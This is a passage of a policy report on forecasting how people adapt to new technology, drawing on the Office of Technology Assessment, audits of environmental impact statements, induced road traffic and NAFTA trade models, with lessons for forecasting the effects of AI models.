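The Office of Technology Assessment published *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America* in September 1995, the month it closed. The report covered the next 10 to 20 years and argued that computers and telecommunications would let firms and households spread out. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Communications Technology and Settlement Patterns* gives the classic example of a bank that keeps its front office in a crowded city centre and moves its back office to a rural area or another country.

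The Office expected most growth to go to outer suburbs and medium-sized metropolitan areas. It thought information technology would not rescue the rural economy, because the routine work that was easiest to relocate was also the easiest to automate. City centres would keep the highly skilled work that people prefer to do face to face. But outside the business districts, many central cities and the older suburbs around them would remain "the weakest part of metropolitan economies" for twenty years or more. They would struggle to compete without policies to help them.

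Some of these forecasts proved accurate. Rural counties as a group lost population between 2010 and 2020. Greater Austin, a medium-sized area in 1990, had doubled in population by 2010. Detroit's population fell from 1.03 million to 714,000 between 1990 and 2010.

But New York City grew from 7.3 million to 8.2 million people in the same period. Brooklyn, the kind of place outside the main business district that the Office worried about, gained about 200,000. In the early 2010s, Brookings found that the main cities of large metropolitan areas were growing faster than their suburbs for the first time in decades. The Office had listed crime among the reasons firms and families left, and the national rate of violent crime roughly halved between 1991 and 2010, a change that a study of fibre-optic cable would not have revealed.

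The Office also expected costs in different regions to become more equal as firms moved to cheaper places. Regional incomes had been converging for a century, but by then the convergence had slowed sharply, and housing in San Francisco and New York became far more expensive than elsewhere. The technology industry concentrated in a few of the most expensive cities, even though it had the best tools for working remotely.

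The Office predicted the right direction for rural areas, many suburbs and Detroit, but the wrong one for New York. Because the forecast referred only to "many" central cities, exceptions like New York did not disprove it, but a mayor in 1995 could not have told whether it applied to his city. Again, the Office did not predict the size of the changes.

For 25 years, the Office of Technology Assessment's predictions about working from home seemed less accurate than they turned out to be. It expected most telecommuters to work from home or a nearby centre, perhaps two or three days a week, and so to live farther out but still within reach of the office. In 2019 only 5.7 per cent of American workers mainly worked from home. The share reached 17.9 per cent in 2021, after the pandemic made employers try software that had been ready for years. Part-time attendance of the kind the Office described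 then became ordinary in many firms.

The report listed 18 policy options, and the Office rated each for its effect on federal spending and on the roles of federal and local government. The options included tax-free savings for firms that cleaned up polluted land and a rule barring federal agencies from taking part in bidding between cities for the agencies' offices.

### What people predicted about the telephone

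The 1995 study treated communication at a distance as a force that mainly disperses people. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, had already found that the telephone's effect was more mixed. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students collected predictions made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, and compared them with what happened. Pool concluded that the telephone had helped people move to the suburbs and had also helped firms fill skyscrapers, because a tall office building would hardly work if messengers had to carry every message by lift.

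Some early forecasts about the telephone were good. In 1878, when most customers rented telephones in pairs for a private line, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network of cables that would connect houses, shops and factories through a central office. The following year, however, William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because Britain had plenty of messenger boys.

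Both men knew how the device worked. Preece was even right about the price of messengers at the time, but he treated the telephone as a substitute for an existing service and assumed nothing else would change. In Pool's account, the better forecasters combined an understanding of the technology with a market analysis of who would pay, how much, and what kind of system could serve them at that price. Many of them were also in the business, so they could help make their own forecasts come true. An outside agency doesn't have this advantage, though an AI developer may.

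It is hard to decide when to grade such forecasts, because one that looked foolish in 1983 might look better today. A post on ibiblio, an online library, recommends Pool's book but remarks that, with mobile phones, the telephone is still developing.

Forecasts of technologies have a mixed record too. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) checks 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. More than half did not occur in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field, perhaps because chips improved so steadily. The computing record is encouraging for forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, but it does not cover how employers or cities respond. The Office had trouble predicting those responses, though it got the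 spread of computers broadly right.

### Early warning or service to committees

The conflict built into the 1972 Act surfaced within a few years. Russell Peterson, the Office's second director, wanted it to return to foresight and drew up a list of priorities for future study. Blair recalls in *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with Statecraft, that many Board members also chaired committees and saw the list as a threat to the studies they wanted done right away. The Board members won, and Peterson left after about a year. His successor, Jack Gibbons, looked for a compromise.

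The committees have a point that an early warning none of them asked for may go unread. But they ask about bills already in front of them, so an agency that works to their timetable will learn about a consequence at roughly the same time as everyone else.

Blair's best example of successful foresight is a 1980s study on opening the electricity industry to competition. Utilities were warning that the system would fail. The Office concluded that it would not, provided that Congress proceeded carefully, and Blair told Statecraft that this is what happened. However, he ran the Office's energy programme, so he is judging his own work, and California's new electricity market collapsed into rolling blackouts in 2000 and 2001. The forecast is also difficult to refute, because any failure, including California's, could be attributed to a lack of care.

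### Slow reports and charges of bias

Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decision. With studies taking up to two years, this must often have been true. The Office's defenders answer that the printed report was only part of the service. During the Clean Air Act debate, for example, staff who had worked on an assessment answered questions from both parties about how particular provisions would affect particular states. Much of the delay came from the panels and outside review, which were the reason to trust the results. Two years is a long time to wait when a bill is pending, but it is much shorter than the decades that offices and cities took to adapt.

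The charge of bias centred on missile defence. In 1984 the Office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, which cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the conservative Heritage Foundation accused at least one division of the Office of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. Blair, who was there, says the dispute was technical and the system as first conceived would not have worked.

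Heritage also praised the Office's independence and quality controls in the same paper. Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, made a broader objection that is harder to answer. He argued that choosing which effects of a technology to study and which options to list involves values, however fair the staff are. Focusing a study of office automation on the number of clerical jobs, for example, is already a judgment about what matters. A board with equal numbers from both parties can limit this problem but not remove it.

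The Wilson Center report also criticized the Office for not explaining how one technology can set off a cascade of later social and technical changes, or how apparently unrelated technologies interact. This criticism seems fair for the study of cities, but less so for the 1985 report, whose model at least included such a cascade.

### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with their own staff. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended the Office's funding, called its work good but said other agencies duplicated it. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the proposed replacements were auditors, librarians and budget analysts with their own jobs to do. A plan to keep a smaller version of the Office inside the Congressional Research Service failed.

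Blair does not think missile defence was the main reason. He told Statecraft that the Office had served committee leaders for twenty years and had few supporters among ordinary members. A third of the members were new, and many of them did not know what the Office was. It was also a convenient target, because its opponents could say they had abolished an entire agency while cutting only about 1 per cent of the legislative budget. So the side that won the argument over foresight had also left the Office dependent on a small group of committee leaders.

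Critics attacked the Office for being slow, partisan, expensive and redundant. Few of them seem to have asked how often its forecasts came true. Its defenders would say forecast accuracy was the wrong test, since the Office's purpose was to inform choices. A warning that leads Congress to act may prevent what it describes, and a clear list of options can help even when nobody knows what will happen. Blair once told a congressman who already had plenty of scientists to consult that he needed "a house inspector", meaning someone independent to check what the others were telling him.

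This is a good defence of the institution, but not of the forecasts discussed here. There is little sign that Congress did anything large enough to save clerical jobs in the 1990s or to revive Brooklyn, so those predictions probably didn't fail because Congress acted on them.

### Successors in Washington and Europe

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the Office's work. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 of the agency's budget for a trial assessment, which covered biometric identification at borders. The agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science and technology office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Blair doubts that it has matched the old Office's peer review and access to outside experts.

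It has since published several assessments of generative AI. The one most relevant to adaptation, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), says that definitive statements about the risks are difficult to make because the technology is changing quickly and developers do not disclose some key technical information. Like its predecessor, the agency offers policy options instead of a prediction, including keeping things as they are.

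European parliaments copied the idea while the OTA was still running. The Netherlands set up an office in 1986, the European Parliament in 1987, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. Denmark's office did the most to involve the public, giving panels of ordinary citizens time to question experts and write their own conclusions. This answers part of Sclove's complaint about whose values count. Like the OTA, the Danish office still lost its regular state funding to budget cuts, around the end of 2011.

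Reviving the American Office would be legally simple because Congress never repealed the 1972 Act. It would only have to fund the Office and appoint a new Board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left it out. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead. Blair would accept either course, though he thinks starting again would be easier. He also wants any revived Office to serve ordinary members as well as committee chairs.

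## Environmental impact statements and the audits of their predictions

Congress could ignore the Office of Technology Assessment's advice, but since 1970 the law has required American federal agencies to predict in writing what their large projects will do before approving them. Many other countries have adopted similar requirements. An environmental impact statement, the document that contains these predictions, resembles a compulsory release test that covers more than the product itself. Researchers have since gone back to more than a thousand of these predictions to see what happened.

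### What US law has required since 1970

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It requires a "detailed statement" for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". These can include building a dam or permitting a private company to dig a mine on federal land. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on the Act, stresses in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that the Act prescribes a procedure and not a result. NEPA itself does not stop an agency from building a road that it predicts will ruin a marsh.

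The Council issued rules in 1978 that governed the process for more than four decades:

1. The agency decides how much review the project needs. Routine actions need none. If the effects look minor or uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, and if they look significant it writes a full statement.
2. It announces the study and asks the public and other agencies what to cover.
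3. Its staff or consultants describe the area as it is, list the alternatives, including doing nothing, and predict the effects of each.
4. It publishes a draft, collects comments and answers them in the final statement.
5. An official picks an alternative and explains the choice. Opponents can sue if they think the agency skipped something important.

Nobody then had to compare the predictions with the outcome. The rules called for monitoring promised remedies, such as noise barriers, but left wider monitoring largely up to the agency.

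According to White House figures in Waters (2026), *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, statements took an average of about 4.2 years to prepare as of 2022, so lack of time was not the difficulty. Major statements ran to roughly 1,700 pages with their appendices, compared with about 400 in the 1970s.

### Indirect effects and induced growth

Under the 1978 rules, a direct effect happens at the same time and place as the project. An indirect effect is "later in time or farther removed in distance" but still reasonably foreseeable. If an agency builds a motorway junction on a field, the loss of the field is a direct effect, and the warehouses and housing estates that follow are indirect effects. The rules gave such induced growth as an example, along with the related changes in population and land use. So the rules defined something very like second-order adaptation and required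 agencies to predict it.

They had to do so only where the physical environment was also affected. In the mid-1970s the Army planned to move work away from a depot at Lexington, Kentucky, and the area would have lost more than 2,600 civilian jobs. Local people sued for an impact statement, but in *Breckinridge v. Rumsfeld* (1976) a federal appeals court ruled against them because the harm was economic. The 1978 rules likewise did not require a statement for economic or social effects alone, but an agency already writing one had to discuss those effects where they were interrelated with physical effects.

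The Supreme Court further limited which effects agencies must study in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, regulators considered letting the undamaged reactor restart. Residents argued that fear of a restart would harm their health and that regulators had to study this harm. The Court accepted that NEPA covers health but held that an effect needs a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. It thought the causal chain in this case was too long, because the alleged harm would result from people's perception of the risk of another accident after the restart.

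Most economic adaptation also depends on what people believe and decide. But the ruling did not remove all such effects from the law. The rules still covered induced growth, which depends on the decisions of builders and house buyers.

### How the law changed in 2025 and 2026

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents wanted the federal railway regulator to study the additional drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled for the regulator, 8–0. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Court held that such effects arise from separate projects and fall outside the required review. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records that the Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a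 review should reach.

Under the opinion, some distant effects may still count, such as harm to fish many miles downstream from a project that pollutes the water. Oil wells that other companies drill because the railway exists need not count. This boundary is awkward for anyone interested in adaptation, because it excludes many of the effects that depend on other people's decisions.

The government-wide rules are gone too. They rested on an order that President Carter issued in 1977 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and it removed its rules in an interim measure that February. It received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them campaign form letters, and made the removal final without changes on 8 January 2026. Agencies have meanwhile written their own procedures. In guidance from September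 2025, the Council told them they need only consider the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

In October 2026 the legal scholar Dan Farber wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that NEPA had been "dramatically weakened" in three years. Congress then weakened it further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House approved it on 1 December (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026), and the president signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

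As Waters describes the bill before it passed, agencies would consider only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the immediate project, a phrase from the Three Mile Island case. They would leave out effects that are speculative, separated by time or place, or related to other projects. In 1978, an "indirect" effect was roughly one separated by time or place. Congress amended the bill before passing it, so the enacted wording may differ, and agencies and courts have yet to apply it. As of early December 2026, federal agencies still have to write impact statements, but those statements seem likely to cover much less of how people respond.

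Supporters of the law make a serious argument that lawsuits delay projects. According to White House figures, even unsuccessful NEPA lawsuits delayed projects by a median of 18 months, and those projects include the power lines that wind and solar farms need. Critics reply that agencies will now have little reason to do the analysis well. In *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) objects that the amended bill would let a court send a review back for more work but not cancel the permit, however inadequate the review was.

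### What the audits found

In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and his colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements chosen to be representative. They found relatively few forecasts that were plainly wrong, and even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated. But only 30 per cent of the outcomes were close to the forecast without qualification, and almost as many forecasts passed as accurate mainly because they were so vague.

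An impact statement might predict that "some increase in noise may occur". That is true whether the new road is deafening or barely audible, and the "may" arguably makes it true even if noise doesn't increase at all. An auditor who counts such a forecast as correct rewards the author for being vague. In the American audit, counting the vague successes along with the precise ones would raise the score from 30 per cent to almost 60.

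The other option is to leave these forecasts out, as mostly happened in the largest British audit. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects by visiting the sites, interviewing people and reading documents. They could check 488 (56 per cent), of which 383 (79 per cent) were accurate or nearly so and 105 were inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because nobody had collected the data, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the prediction depended on timing.

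The 79 per cent that people remember covers only the predictions that could be checked. If every unchecked prediction was wrong, the true figure is 44 per cent, and if every one was right, it is 88. Neither extreme is plausible, and nobody knows where between them the true figure lies. I would not assume it is 79. Authors tend to be vague when they don't know what will happen, which would make the unchecked predictions less accurate than the rest, although data can also be missing for ordinary reasons, such as a broken noise meter.

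Few forecasts are precise to begin with. At an earlier stage of the British work, Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, counted 366 predictions for eight projects and found that 78 per cent were qualitative, with no number to compare with a measurement.

Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian statements, published in 1991, tested only quantified predictions about important impacts, and only where someone had monitored the result. This ruled out the great majority of statements. On a scale where a perfect match scores 100 per cent, the average accuracy was 44 per cent. Accuracy was lower where the damage was more severe than predicted (33 per cent) than where it was as predicted or milder (53 per cent). The three audits measured accuracy differently, so their scores can't be used to rank the countries, but the stricter audits did report lower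 scores.

More encouragingly, Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that the British statements had failed to predict. People who write statements apparently know what kinds of effects a quarry or a bypass will have, even when they misjudge the size of those effects. But an auditor who starts from the statement and visits the site will probably miss a shop that closes in the next town, so the count may be too low for the indirect economic effects that matter here.

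### Forecasts of jobs, people and taxes

A project's noise and dust depend largely on its design, which the developer controls, but its effects on population and employment also depend on what many other people decide. In 1982 the sociologist Steve Murdock and his colleagues compared the 1980 census with the populations that American impact statements had projected for places near large projects. The projections were often far off, particularly for small towns.

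Modest errors can compound into a large one. To forecast a town's growth, an analyst multiplies the number of workers by the share who will move in from elsewhere, their average household size and the share who will choose that town. If each of the four figures is 20 per cent too high, the forecast is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times the true number, and a town that relies on it will plan a school about twice as large as it needs.

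The project may also not last. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned its Colony oil-shale project in western Colorado, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. The decision to abandon it had more to do with the oil price than with anything in a local population model.

Developers also have a reason to forecast benefits optimistically, because officials weigh those benefits against the damage. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the critical habitat of endangered caribou. Using public documents, including the companies' financial reports, they found that 59 per cent of the forecast employment and 34 per cent of the forecast corporate tax revenue had materialised.

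Tax revenue was probably the harder of the two to predict, because it depends on profit. Suppose a mine expects to sell coal at $150 a tonne and spend $120 producing it. If the price is 10 per cent lower, at $135, profit falls from $30 to $15 a tonne, and revenue from a tax on profit halves. That could explain a large error without any dishonesty, but not why the errors favoured approval, though three mines in one industry are too few to establish a general bias. Both measures were direct effects of the mines. Collard and colleagues did not examine whether local wages rose or other employers lost staff to the mines, and a forecaster who misses a mine's own payroll by two-fifths is unlikely to predict those indirect effects accurately.

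Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, has a much better record so far. In 2018 and 2019 a team from Oxford Brookes University compared the developer's predictions with the results from the first two and a half years of building, and counted a prediction as accurate if the two figures differed by no more than 10 per cent. The workforce was slightly larger than predicted. Recruitment from within 90 minutes' travel was close to the forecast, and lorry deliveries stayed below their daily limit of 750. More than 90 per cent of workers used the park-and-ride buses.

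The developer could help make most of these predictions come true, because it hired the workers, trained local people, scheduled the lorries and paid for the buses. It had less control over where people lived and parked. Workers from outside the area concentrated in the town of Bridgwater and in private rented housing much more than the developer had predicted. Some left their cars in nearby villages, which nobody had expected and the villagers resented. The housing result is hard to count as a clear failure, because the developer had made predictions only for the busiest years of construction, not for the years before. The team found too little public data on air, water and wildlife to audit those predictions at all.

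### Why new roads fill up

Road building is a harder test of whether officials use what they know about adaptation. When a road gets faster, people make trips they would have skipped, firms send more goods by lorry, and families move farther out. Transport researchers call the extra driving induced traffic. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1962, and a British government advisory committee accepted it in 1994.

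Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner measured how much new road capacity increases driving in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), using data on American metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow anyway, so Duranton and Turner used old maps, including the 1947 plan for the interstate highways and the railways of 1898, to isolate differences in road capacity that had little to do with recent demand. They found that driving on interstates rises almost exactly in proportion to their total lane length, with an elasticity of about 1.03. Most of the increase came from residents driving more, freight, and people moving in, and little came from traffic shifting from other roads.

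Suppose a city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of interstate carrying 15 million vehicle-kilometres a day, and it adds 100 lane-kilometres. If *E* is the elasticity of driving with respect to capacity, driving is multiplied by 1.1^*E* and traffic per lane by 1.1^(*E*−1).

| Elasticity *E* | Driving per day, million vehicle-km | Daily vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed traffic) | 15.0 | 13,636 |
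| 0.5 | 15.7 | 14,302 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 15,000 |
| 1.03 | 16.5 | 15,043 |

A study that assumes fixed traffic predicts that each lane will carry 9 per cent fewer vehicles, so cars will move more freely and may well pollute less. With the measured response, driving increases by about 10 per cent and the lanes are as full as before. The fixed-traffic study can therefore predict less pollution when there will be more. The algebra is the same as in the earlier example of a service that needs half as much labour, but here economists have measured the elasticity.

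Defenders of new roads rightly point out that the extra trips are worth something to the people who make them, and that a wider road gets more people to work even when it is full. That is a good reason to argue that the road is worth the pollution. The elasticity is also an average for whole metropolitan areas over about a decade, and the effect of a single bypass may differ, which is a good reason to publish a range. Neither is a good reason to predict no extra driving at all.

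Many official studies have done roughly that. Jamey Volker, Amy Lee and Susan Handy (2020) compared the environmental reviews of five highway expansions in California with estimates based on the published elasticities. The reviews generally overlooked the induced driving or put it well below what the research implied. Five projects in one state cannot establish a national rate, and no national figure seems to exist. In 2006 an official at the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a study of 20 completed transport projects to check their predictions, including those of induced travel and induced growth. The proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, noted that there was little or no information on how accurate such predictions were. The study would have cost between $100,000 and $249,000, a small sum for a highway department.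 AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, now lists the proposal as archived.

Agencies left this out even though the 1978 rules named induced growth and the research was easy to find. One reason is that many traffic models hold the location of homes and jobs constant, and changing that is expensive. Another is that the agency that writes the study usually also wants to build the road, and the time drivers save is a large part of its case. If new traffic uses up those savings, the agency loses much of its case.

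California has since shown that a rule can help. In 2020 the test under the state's own environmental review law changed from how much a project delays drivers to how much driving it causes, and the state transport department began recommending a calculator Volker and colleagues had developed from the published elasticities. Federal law may be moving the other way. Under the 2026 Act, an agency might well leave out the housing estates that produce many of the cars on a new road, though it could hardly argue that the cars themselves are unrelated to the road.

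### Why hardly anyone checks

Researchers have audited impact statements for more than forty years, but mostly as academic projects. In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues note that regulators and developers are often criticized for largely neglecting follow-up. Checks came late even for water pollution from mines, an obvious danger. The preface to Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* says there was no known earlier systematic comparison of predicted and actual water quality at mines in the United States or anywhere else.

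Checking a forecast costs money, and the developer already has its permit by the time anyone can measure the project's effects. A company that builds one power station in a generation gains little from learning how wrong its forecast was, and an agency that finds an error gives its opponents evidence for the next lawsuit. The project may also have changed since the forecast. Agencies often review a road when engineers have completed only about 30 per cent of the design, so the road an auditor examines may differ from the one in the forecast.

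When someone does pay for monitoring, the results can be useful for decades. The Oxford Brookes researchers had monitored the building of Sizewell B, Britain's previous nuclear power station, which opened in 1995. Planners of later stations used those records, and the developer has used the Hinkley findings in planning Sizewell C. The European Union changed its law in 2014 to require monitoring of significant harmful effects, and Britain adopted the change before leaving the EU.

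### Adaptive management

In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling proposed a different response to poor forecasts. He argued that managers should treat a forecast as a hypothesis, monitor what happens, and change how they run the project when the results differ. They still need the forecast to know what to measure and to recognize unexpected results.

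Glen Canyon Dam, a well-known case, traps the sand that used to replenish the river's beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon. In 1996 the government released an artificial flood to rebuild them, but much of the new sand soon washed away. Scientists learned that floods work better just after a tributary has delivered fresh sand, and since 2012 managers have timed the releases accordingly. Turning the experiment into a standing policy took 16 years, even though it involved only one dam on one river.

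The Oxford Brookes team recommended setting three levels for each indicator at future nuclear stations and other large projects. The first level triggers a warning. The developer acts at the second, before the impact reaches its upper limit, and carries out a plan that everyone agreed on beforehand if the indicator passes the third. If the indicator were local rents, the developer might open more rooms in its own workers' housing.

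Agreeing on the response in advance is important because "we will monitor and adapt" can otherwise be a way to get approval without promising anything. Monitoring and adapting also cannot reverse some damage, such as the loss of a caribou herd.

Adaptive management also requires someone to have the power to change a project's terms, which investors dislike. Geman reports that renewable energy groups wanted the 2026 Act to make permits harder to revoke, after the Trump administration had obstructed their projects. Bookbinder (2026) argues in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on the original bill, that the bill would lock in the terms of every federal permit, so that no later government could make them more protective whatever happened. Both sides have a point, since a wind farm is hard to finance if any new president can cancel it, but monitoring is of little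 use if nobody can tighten a permit in response to the results.

### What could carry over to AI models

NEPA would rarely apply to the release of an AI model. A company's decision to release one is not ordinarily a federal action, and even under the 1978 rules its effects on employment would not by themselves have required an environmental impact statement. The question is whether the method is worth borrowing.

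The most useful part to borrow would be a forecast that someone can later show to be wrong, with a number, a date, a place or occupation, and the data that will be used to check it. The Oxford Brookes team wanted every impact statement to contain a chapter listing these indicators before construction starts, and an AI developer could write the same kind of chapter in a few weeks. The developer could also follow the Californian example and replace the assumption that nobody changes their behaviour with a measured average wherever economists have one. For AI they often don't yet, and a range would then be more honest than a single figure or no estimate.

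The comparison with doing nothing is harder to apply to AI models. If a state decides not to build a road, no one else builds it, but if one company holds back a model, its customers may buy a similar one elsewhere. A four-year study would also come too late for a product that its maker replaces within months. American agencies have long had a partial answer in the programmatic statement, which covers a group of related actions, such as oil leasing across a region. The same format would suit a forecast for AI models as a group.

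Auditors of an AI model's effects would lose their biggest practical advantage, a single site to study. The Hinkley team knew which town to study and could compare the developer's workforce figures with the forecast. People use a model in many places at once, often inside other companies' software, so auditors could not collect such figures in one place.

An AI model is in one respect easier to change than a dam, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it within hours. But the company cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded, and restricting a model would not restore jobs that customers had already cut. The trigger levels that the Oxford Brookes team proposed work only if someone can carry out the agreed response. On a building site, that would usually be the developer. If a monitor found that junior accounting jobs had fallen past an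 agreed level, the AI developer, the employers and the government could each reasonably say that someone else should respond.

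## NAFTA: economic models of adjustment compared with what happened

Trade economists had been building people's responses into their forecasts since the 1970s, whereas many official road studies assumed that drivers would not respond to a new road. When Canada, Mexico and the United States negotiated NAFTA, the free trade agreement that took effect in January 1994, several teams published detailed predictions of how each industry would adjust. Of the 12 studies at a 1992 conference organised by the US International Trade Commission, 10 used the same kind of model (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy*, 2018).

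Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006) quotes an article in The Economist, which observed that twelve years after NAFTA took effect, economists had "shown little inclination to go back and check" their models' predictions. One exception was Timothy Kehoe of the University of Minnesota, who had worked on one of the models.

### How a general equilibrium model works

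A general equilibrium model is a set of equations for a whole economy, in which a change in one market can affect all the others. To forecast the effects of a trade agreement, economists go through these steps:

1. Divide each country into consumers, a government and perhaps a few dozen industries. Consumers sell their labour and capital to the industries and spend the income on goods. The industries also buy from one another, and the government collects taxes and tariffs.
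2. Set the model's parameters so that it reproduces the actual prices and quantities of a base year.
3. Remove the tariffs that the agreement will abolish.
4. Solve for the new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market at once.
5. Compare the new solution with the base year. The difference is the forecast.

Suppose Mexico drops its tariff on American steel pipe. Mexican builders buy more of it, American mills hire workers and Mexican mills shrink. In the model, the workers they lay off find other jobs, perhaps sewing clothes for a slightly lower wage. Clothing then costs less to make, and Mexico exports more of it. Acemoglu's formula for AI adds up the savings task by task and does not include indirect effects like these.

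The models still normally kept productivity and tastes as they were in the base year. Many also held the capital stock fixed, although some let investment flow into Mexico. The GTAP model, which governments now use widely, also keeps total employment constant. The models' parameters describe how people behaved before the agreement, so the Lucas critique applies to them as well.

The assumption that turned out to matter most, which many of the models take from the economist Paul Armington, is that the same product from two countries counts as two different goods. An elasticity, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between them. If a 10 per cent tariff disappears and nothing else changes, purchases of the import rise by a factor of 1.1^σ relative to the home-made product, or by 33 per cent if σ = 3. Imports worth $100 million become $133 million, imports worth $10,000 become $13,300, and imports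 of zero stay at zero however large σ is.

### What the models predicted and what happened

*Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, by Kehoe and Kehoe, summarised the results of four modelling teams, which predicted that NAFTA would raise economic welfare by 2 to 5 per cent of GDP in Mexico and by about 0.1 per cent in the United States, with no noticeable gain for Canada. These overall estimates have held up fairly well. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) report in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* that later studies generally agree that NAFTA had little effect on employment, prices and welfare. But a model that holds total employment fixed would have predicted no change in it under any trade agreement, so being right about employment is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Kehoe noted that the economists had still done better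 than Ross Perot, the presidential candidate who warned that NAFTA would pull American jobs into Mexico.

The forecasts of trade were much worse. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, a paper that came out in book form in 2005, examined three prominent models: the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model of all three countries, the Cox-Harris model of Canada and the Sobarzo model of Mexico. He concluded that they had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade. Fox and colleagues give figures for the first of these, with exports measured relative to each country's GDP:

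| Exports of | Predicted growth | Actual growth, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4.3% | 66.7% |
| Mexico | 50.8% | 120.3% |
| United States | 2.9% | 39.2% |

The actual figures cover exports to every country, so some of the growth was unrelated to NAFTA. The model did correctly predict that Mexico's trade would grow most.

Governments wanted these models mainly to learn which industries would gain and which would lose. *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade* (Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, 2013) tested this by comparing the predicted growth of each industry's trade with its actual growth between 1989 and 2009. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions matched the pattern across industries perfectly, and 0 that they were no guide to it. The Brown-Deardorff-Stern model's average correlation, weighted by the size of trade, was 0.00. The Cox-Harris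 model had correlations of 0.06 for Canada's exports and 0.04 for its imports.

The Sobarzo model's predictions for Mexico's exports to its neighbours had a respectable correlation of 0.43 with what happened, though they badly underestimated the size of those exports. For imports, the correlation was −0.12. The model predicted, for example, that Mexico's imports of chemicals would fall by 2.7 per cent relative to GDP, but they rose by 218.5 per cent.

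### Goods that countries had barely traded

Kehoe traced much of the models' failure to products that the three countries had hardly traded before. His 2014 talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, described Canada's exports to Mexico. Of 1,855 products, the 1,326 least traded together made up a tenth of trade, as did the six most traded. After an agreement, the least-traded products grow fastest as a group, which Kehoe said always contains hundreds of products.

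The models could not produce the large growth in goods that were barely traded before NAFTA, because under the Armington assumption a tariff cut multiplies whatever trade already exists. They also left out the fixed costs of exporting. One later explanation is that a firm can reach its first foreign customers cheaply but pays more and more for each additional group. Removing a tariff would then help a firm with few foreign customers find many more, while adding few for a firm that already sells throughout the foreign market.

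Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl turned the pattern into a very simple forecasting rule. List the products from the least traded to the most, and mark those that together make up the first 10 per cent of trade. If *s* is the share of an industry's exports that comes from the marked products, then

predicted growth = *a* + *b* × *s*

where *b* is positive. To rank the industries, a forecaster needs only *s*, which comes from figures that existed before the agreement. Canadian chemical exports to the United States show how it works. The marked products made up 38 per cent of them in 1989, well above average, and went on to grow by 187 per cent relative to Canada's GDP, while the rest grew by 47 per cent. Together that comes to about 100 per cent. The Brown-Deardorff-Stern model had predicted a fall of 3.1 per cent.

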